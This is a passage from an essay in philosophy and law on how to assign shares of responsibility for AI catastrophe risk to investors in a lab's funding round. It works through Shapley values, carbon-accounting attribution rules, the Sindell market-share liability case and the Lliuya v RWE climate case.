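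Her own objection is that a useless act does no part of the work. She adds a man called Small to the group at the car, a healthy adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and nobody else's effort gets easier. The group has a duty to move the car, but pushing cannot be Small's fair share of that duty, because his push does not help move the car. She argues that if a single act makes no difference to a collective harm, calling it a fair share does not explain why anyone should do it, so someone must first show that the act can help.

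She also considers people who keep their water while others pour theirs into a cart for thirsty men. If the only complaint is that they have kept something the others gave up, they could answer it by pouring their pints on the ground. The complaint gives them no reason to pour the water into the cart. Similarly, if an investor treats other funds unfairly because she profits while they abstain, she could remove the unfair advantage by investing in the lab and burning the profits, but the lab would still have her money.

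Cullity replies that a contribution can be perceptible even if its effect on the result is not. A pint of water, for example, is easy to see. Nefsky answers, rightly, that this does not show that the pint is useful. Similarly, anyone would notice a $2 billion investment, but it may still leave the size of a funding round unchanged.

A better reply changes the car example so that everyone is like Small. If thousands of people with his condition could move the car together, it no longer seems odd to say that each should push. Nefsky largely agrees, but she takes this as a sign that each push is not superfluous in such a case, and thinks that philosophers must explain why before they appeal to fairness. She does not deny that there are fair shares, only that they can provide this explanation.

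Her objection also applies differently to investing and refusing. In a footnote, she distinguishes Small from an ordinary person at the car whom others could replace. The ordinary person's push helps move the car, which would move without him only because someone else would push instead. Small's push does nothing, whether or not anyone replaces him. Investing $2 billion resembles the ordinary push, since it pays for $2 billion of computing power, staff and research. Refusing to invest in an oversubscribed round resembles Small's push, since the lab ends up with the same money. The objection is therefore strong against a fair-share duty to stay out of such a round, but weak against making an investor who joined pay for part of the damage.

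People sometimes owe something for harm that was not their fault, so it can be fair to charge someone for doing what she had no duty to avoid, even though it may seem unjust. Kutz, whose account of participation applied to the Series H investors, gives the example of two friends having a picnic. One of them ruins a bed of flowers with the blanket while the other is fetching drinks. Kutz thinks the one who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost. The case for charging the investor is stronger, because she could foresee the risk and expected to be paid for taking it.

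Nefsky accepts that if there is a useful task other than pushing, fairness may require Small to do it. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023) suggests what such a task might be when harm results from many uncoordinated acts. Kahn argues for a duty of restraint when serious harm is close and restraint could help to prevent it, and for a long-term duty to organise so that governments or other bodies prevent the harm reliably and spread the burden fairly. An investor whose refusal would only free a place in the round for someone else could work for a rule that binds all investors, which could keep that place from being filled.

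### The Shapley value

An equal share ignores how much each person contributed, and a pro-rata share ignores whether the contribution was of any use. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a third method in 1953. It lists every order in which the contributors might have joined, records what each of them adds on joining, and takes the average over all the orders. In symbols, the share of contributor i is

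φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that does not include i. S has s members, there are n contributors in total, and v(S) is the result that S would produce alone. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved that no other method meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole result; people who contribute in the same way get the same share; someone who never adds anything gets nothing; and if two separate results are added together, so are the shares. The third condition gives his method an advantage over pro-rata shares, because the useless quarter in Nefsky's vending machine earns no credit.

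The two rounds below are invented, and the calculations are not from a published source. In the first, three investors put in $10 billion each, and the round fails if the lab raises less than $20 billion. Whatever order they join in, the second investor completes the $20 billion. Each investor is second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of D. None of them is decisive, because the other two would still have provided the $20 billion.

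In the second round, A puts in $10 billion, B and C put in $5 billion each, and the lab needs $15 billion:

| Order of joining | Running total | Who completes the $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10, 15, 20 | B |
| A, C, B | 10, 15, 20 | C |
| B, A, C | 5, 15, 20 | A |
| C, A, B | 5, 15, 20 | A |
| B, C, A | 5, 10, 20 | A |
| C, B, A | 5, 10, 20 | A |

A gets 4/6 of D, and B and C get 1/6 each. In proportion to their money, the shares would be a half, a quarter and a quarter. A gets more than half because B and C cannot reach $15 billion without her, while she needs only one of them.

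These shares depend heavily on the threshold. If the lab had needed the full $20 billion, each investor's share would have been a third, although A paid twice as much as B. If there had been no threshold and each dollar had added the same harm, each investor's Shapley value would have equalled its pro-rata share. OpenAI's autumn round, which had no known minimum above $11 billion, seems closer to the case without a threshold.

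The method also doesn't determine who counts as a contributor. In the First Rescue Mission, it gives each of the four people on the platform 25 lives. If the calculation includes the fifth person, all five get 20, even the one who stayed at home. Suppose two investors supply the $20 billion that a lab needs, and eight more were each ready to supply $10 billion. If all ten count, each is answerable for a tenth of D, so the eight who paid nothing are together answerable for 80% of it. As the number of willing investors grows, the share of the two who paid shrinks towards zero. If only those two count, each is answerable for half, however many others were ready to replace them. A fair-share rule can therefore give nearly the same result as the replaceability claim, or one that replacement doesn't affect, depending on who counts.

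### When a share is also a chance

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that a person's Shapley share equals her chance of being pivotal if everyone joins with the same probability p, independently of the others, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

In the round with unequal investors, A is pivotal if B or C or both of them join, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². B is pivotal if A joins and C does not, which has probability p(1 − p). Averaging over all values of p gives

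A: ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p)²] dp = 2/3

B: ∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/6

In the general proof, the probability that exactly the s members of a group S join, out of the n − 1 other people, is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging this over all values of p gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the fraction in Shapley's formula. The 1 in 100 chance for a person who knows nothing about 99 others is the special case where contributions are equal.

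Straffin's result gives the Shapley share a meaning that a pro-rata share lacks, but only for someone who knows nothing about how likely people are to join. As soon as an investor learns more, her chance changes and her share does not:

| What she knows about the others | One of three with $10 billion | A, with $10 billion | B, with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their common rate | 33% | 67% | 17% |
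| Each joins with probability 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Each joins with probability 0.9 | 18% | 99% | 9% |
| All are certain to join | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley share | 33% | 67% | 17% |

Complete ignorance does not lead to the Shapley share if each person has a separate unknown rate instead of a common one. The chances are then the same as in the second row. They add up to 150% in the round with equal investors and 125% in the other, so they cannot be shares of a single total. Straffin showed that they match another measure of voting power, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf.

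Suppose that the rescuer in the First Rescue Mission had no idea how likely the other four were to go to the platform. By Straffin's result, he would have a 1 in 5 chance of being the one who makes the rescue possible, so joining would save 20 lives on average. That is more than the ten he could save elsewhere, so he ought to go to the platform. In Parfit's original case, counting his share as 20 lives gives the wrong answer only because he knows that the other four will save the miners without him.

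An investor rarely knows that little. She may have heard that orders are several times the size of the round, or that the lab has extended its deadline twice. She should use what she knows, and once she does, her Shapley share adds nothing to her estimate of what her money will change. Shapley shares could still be used to divide a cost afterwards. Whoever did so would need to know the lab's threshold and decide whether to count the people who were waiting, whereas a pro-rata division requires only a list of what each investor paid.

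## Financed emissions and market-share liability: existing rules that assign shares

Banks and funds already use rules that divide responsibility for carbon emissions. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015, publishes rules for assigning a company's greenhouse gas emissions to the institutions that finance it. More than 670 institutions had joined by November 2025. California's highest court has also used shares, dividing liability among the makers of a harmful drug by their sales. A German court accepted in principle that an energy company could owe part of the cost of protecting a house in Peru from a flood. Of these examples, only PCAF's rules apply to investors, and they require investors to report their share of emissions, not to pay for it.

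### A share of one year's emissions

Under PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025), an institution multiplies a company's emissions for the year by an attribution factor, which is its stake divided by the value of the company. For shares in a listed company,

attribution factor = market value of the shares held ÷ enterprise value including cash

Enterprise value including cash is the market value of all the company's shares, plus its debts and any outside holdings in its subsidiaries. A private company has no market price, so PCAF uses its balance sheet:

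attribution factor = (fraction of the shares held × total equity) ÷ (total equity + total debt)

Total equity is what the owners would have left if the company sold its assets at their value in the accounts and paid its debts. A lender divides the unpaid part of its loan by the same company value.

PCAF includes debt because lenders also help finance a company's emissions, and because the shares of all the financiers then add up to 100%. It doesn't subtract cash, because doing so would push the total above 100%. Suppose a company has 50 in equity, 50 in debt and 20 in cash. The usual definition of enterprise value subtracts the cash, which leaves 80. Shareholders and lenders would then each be responsible for 50/80, or 62.5%, of the emissions, and together for 125%.

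The emissions an investor reports depend on whether it holds the shares on a single day, such as 31 December. An investor who sells the day before reports nothing, and the buyer reports a share of the whole year's emissions. PCAF leaves out derivatives and shares that an institution holds only briefly. It has a separate standard for banks that sell a company's new shares to the public (PCAF, 2023). These banks count only a third of the emissions linked to a deal, according to IR Insider's *New Standard Mandates Banks to Report Emissions Involving Stocks and Bonds Underwriting*.

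Replaceability is no defence under these rules, because the formulas don't include what other financiers would have done. A bank reports the same figure whether it was the only willing lender or one of fifty. PCAF still describes the emissions as "caused by" an institution's loans and investments. That is hard to justify for stock bought on an exchange, since the company gets no money from the buyer. The figure is a reasonable record of who finances a company, but Parfit's objection to assigning shares applies to anyone who uses it to measure what one financier changed.

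### Harm that nobody can trace

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that companies sold between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell's mother had taken it while pregnant, and Sindell blamed it for her own bladder tumour. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and a generation later she could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills.

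In an earlier case, two hunters had fired carelessly towards a man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole damage unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. The court thought it would be unfair to apply the same rule in Sindell's appeal, because only five of the 200 drug companies were before it, and the company that had made the pills might well not be among them.

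The court measured the chance that a company had supplied the pills by its share of all the DES sold to prevent miscarriage. A woman who sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug could recover from each company a part of her damages proportional to its share of sales. A company could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills, as one had already done by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

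These shares of sales stand in for shares of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that DES injured 1,000 women, each suffered $1 million of damage, and one company made a tenth of the drug. That company probably injured about 100 of the women. If all 1,000 sue and the company pays each $100,000, it pays $100 million, which is about the damage it did. The court relied on this match between payment and damage. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay a woman whom it had very probably not injured. Such errors even out over many cases, which answers the objection for DES, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once.

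According to the complaint in *Sindell*, pharmacists filled DES prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, so if one company had stayed out of the market, the others would presumably have supplied its customers. The court treated the identical formula as a reason to divide liability among the companies rather than excuse them. But some company had made the pills that caused each injury, and the court only needed a way to proceed without knowing which one. With an investor, it is clear where her money went but not what would have happened without it. *Sindell* therefore shows that a replaceable producer can be liable for harm it did, which is less than a critic of AI investors needs to show. Sindell also sued the companies, not their shareholders.

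The German case concerned harm that had not happened yet. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, a city below a glacial lake that burst in 1941 and killed several thousand people. He sued the energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting the house equal to the company's share of global greenhouse gas emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the appeal court's summary (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025), the Essen court found that the flood danger would remain even without RWE's emissions, and that no single emitter added enough to the effects of climate change to count. These are two of the excuses Glover distinguished, that an act makes no difference and that the difference is insignificant.

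Lliuya replied that the danger would be smaller without RWE's emissions, even if it did not disappear. By his figures, RWE was responsible for 81,780 cubic metres of the lake's water. RWE answered that the lake's volume sometimes changes by much more than that in a single day.

The appeal court agreed with Lliuya about the law. It found RWE's contribution significant, at 0.38% of the world's industrial CO₂ emissions or 0.24% of the total, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Haftung für globale Emissionen*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service. RWE's emissions were legal, but CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the owner of threatened property can recover costs regardless of fault. The court also held the parent company directly responsible for its subsidiaries' emissions (Greenpeace, 2025). RWE's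 place at the head of the group mattered to that finding, and an investor who owns 0.2% of a lab has no comparable position.

Lliuya lost on the facts. German law allows such a claim only if the damage is imminent, and he could not prove that a flood threatened his house in particular (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Knox, Ivor-Jones and Saint George (2025), in *RWE Case Establishes Legal Precedent for Corporate Climate Accountability Worldwide*, think the decision has significant implications for energy companies in Germany. But RWE did not have to pay anything, so the court never had to apply its reasoning about shares.

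Lliuya's test removes RWE's emissions and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so it ignores the possibility that another company would have burned coal to supply RWE's customers. The test can therefore be used to answer the objection that a contribution is too small, but not the objection that someone else would have made it.

### Three per cent or a fifth of one per cent

A $2 billion investment in Anthropic's Series H was 3.1% of the $65 billion raised, but it bought only 0.21% of the company, which was valued at $965 billion. The investor's share is about fifteen times larger when measured against the round than against the whole company. The parties to the German case could also choose what to measure a share against, since RWE produced 21.59% of Germany's greenhouse gases by Lliuya's account but only 0.47% of the world's CO₂.

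The right denominator depends on which harm the share is a share of. D is the harm that the new money adds, so the new money is the natural denominator. The lab's total effect on the risk also comes from what it raised and built earlier, so the value of the whole company fits better. In an earlier invented example, a funding round added 2 units of expected harm, and the world would have avoided 15 if the lab had never existed. The same figures applied to Series H give the following results, which are not from a published source:

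| Share used | Share of the round effect (2 units) | Share of the lab's total effect (15 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% of the new money | 0.062 | 0.46 |
| 0.21% of the company | 0.004 | 0.031 |

The two sensible combinations, 0.062 and 0.031, differ only by a factor of two. The other two differ by a factor of more than 100, and a hostile critic would be tempted to use one of them and a defensive investor the other. RWE raised a similar point about the lake, arguing that its share, if it had one, could apply only to the extra water that human-caused warming had added.

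PCAF's formula would not have given exactly 0.21% in May 2026, because Anthropic was still private and the formula would have used the equity and debt in its accounts. Suppose those were $100 billion and $25 billion (invented figures). The investor's attribution factor would be 0.21% × 100/125, or 0.17%. A bank that lent Anthropic $2 billion would have a factor of 2/125, or 1.6%, almost ten times the investor's for the same amount of money. The difference arises because the investor paid far more for her shares than their value in the accounts.

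By late November, Anthropic was a listed company worth about $1.5 trillion. The bank's factor therefore falls to 2/1,525, or 0.13%, even though its loan and Anthropic's debt haven't changed. If a company's losses have used up its equity, which PCAF says is common among start-ups, PCAF assigns all the emissions to the lenders and none to the shareholders. These rules are a poor model for a young lab that loses money and has a very high share price, though they may work well enough for a cement maker.

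For new capital, the best denominator is all the money raised for the same expansion, including loans. If Anthropic had borrowed another $35 billion for the data centres that Series H was to pay for, the $2 billion cheque would have been 2% of the total.

Someone who later buys the $2 billion stake from its first owner gives the lab no money, so her share of D is zero, apart from any indirect effect through the share price. PCAF would assign her the seller's whole share from then on. That makes sense for the continuing costs of keeping the lab safe, since she now collects the profits and has any votes that come with the shares. But applying the same rule to the harm the original money did makes less sense, because the first investor could escape responsibility by selling.

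Shares can add up to more than 100% if they come from separate sets of accounts. A company reports all its own emissions and its financiers together report the same emissions again, for a total of 200%. An institution that controls a company must report all of that company's emissions as its own. PCAF accepts some double counting of this kind but tries to prevent it among financiers of the same company. Each of the two careless hunters was likewise liable for 100% of the damage. Such totals are fine unless someone uses them to bill people, because the bills should not add up to more than the cost.

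### What an investor might owe

A share of a risk might oblige an investor to stay out, pay for precautions, buy insurance or compensate victims. It is a poor basis for requiring her to stay out, because staying out is all or nothing. If a lab is so dangerous that nobody should fund it, each investor should refuse, whether her share would be 3.1% or 30%. Shares are more useful for deciding how much each contributor should pay towards the costs of an activity that will continue. Lliuya, for example, asked RWE to help pay for flood protection, not to close its power stations.

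His claim is the best model for a duty to pay for precautions. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the court held that RWE's emissions created a legal relationship with him before any damage had occurred. If making Anthropic's expansion acceptably safe cost $10 billion, a 3.1% share would oblige the Series H investor to pay $308 million, or about 15% of her cheque. At 0.21%, she would owe $21 million, or 1% of the cheque.

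If every investor in the round has to pay such a charge, it does not matter who is replaceable. Whoever replaces an investor who drops out pays instead, so the precautions get the same money. With a voluntary donation, the replacement may give nothing. But it is hard to know which precautions the charge should pay for. Lliuya could name a volume of water, about 7 million cubic metres, at which experts would consider the lake safe, but nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI lab.

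Insurance could cover disasters that leave the insurer solvent. The Supreme Court of California thought that drug companies could insure the risk of injury and spread the cost among the public. For illustration, if an AI lab had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and the investor's 3.1% would be $31 million. But the insurer would need access to $1 trillion to pay the claim. A policy against human extinction would be worthless, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

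No one could be compensated after human extinction, so an investor who thinks only about what she might have to pay has no reason to avoid it, however large her liability on paper. Compensation also works badly after very large disasters that people survive, because shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. If the damage came to $1 trillion, her 3.1% share would be $31 billion, but she would lose only the $2 billion she invested. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $29 billion.

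A government could instead charge investors in advance for the expected harm. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. Investors in a round that raised the chance of this by 1 in 1.2 million would together owe about $65 billion, the full amount raised in Series H. If the charge were split in proportion to investment, each investor would owe as much as she had put in, whether that was $2 billion or $2 million. (This calculation is also illustrative and not from a published source.) If the risk were much higher, hardly anyone would invest, and a duty to pay one's share would have the same effect as a duty to stay out. The exact share therefore matters mainly for smaller disasters and for the cost of precautions.

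### Tonnes, pills and probabilities

All three rules divide something people can count. PCAF grades emissions data from 1 (verified by an auditor) to 5 (roughly estimated from industry averages). Even the worst grade relies on measurements of similar companies, while nobody has an average rate of catastrophe for AI labs. In *Sindell*, women had already fallen ill, and each company's pills contained the same compound. An investor in AI may know that she supplied 3.1% of the money, but experts disagree about the size of D and even whether it is positive.

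The path from money to AI harm is also less regular than the path from emissions to climate damage. The German court, quoted in Klein (2025), said that on Lliuya's account the steps from RWE's emissions to the damage were nearly linear, free of chance events and physically calculable. A tonne of CO₂ has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but a dollar's effect on AI risk depends on which lab gets it and whether the lab spends it on training a model or on guarding one.

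A careful AI lab might also lower the total risk, whereas a tonne of emitted CO₂ always adds to warming. PCAF partly addresses this problem by requiring institutions to report the carbon a company removes from the air separately from its emissions. Its supplement *Financed avoided emissions & forward-looking metrics* (2025) covers avoided emissions. An AI investor could likewise report the danger from her lab's own models separately from the danger the lab averts elsewhere. She would then have to defend each figure, though she would still need the net figure to decide whether to invest.

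Lliuya lost even though he could identify the lake, the house and RWE's share of emissions, and the court's experts had visited the site. Someone who sued an AI lab's investors over a future catastrophe would have far less evidence. But the investors would be in a worse position than RWE in one respect, because they heard the warnings before they invested, often from the labs' founders. Klein notes that the effects of burning fossil fuels have been foreseeable since 1965, by which time much of the coal industry already existed.

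A charge for precautions avoids many of these problems, because the total to be divided is an actual bill. Investors could split the cost of monitoring a lab's models without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, as long as they agreed the monitoring was worth the money.
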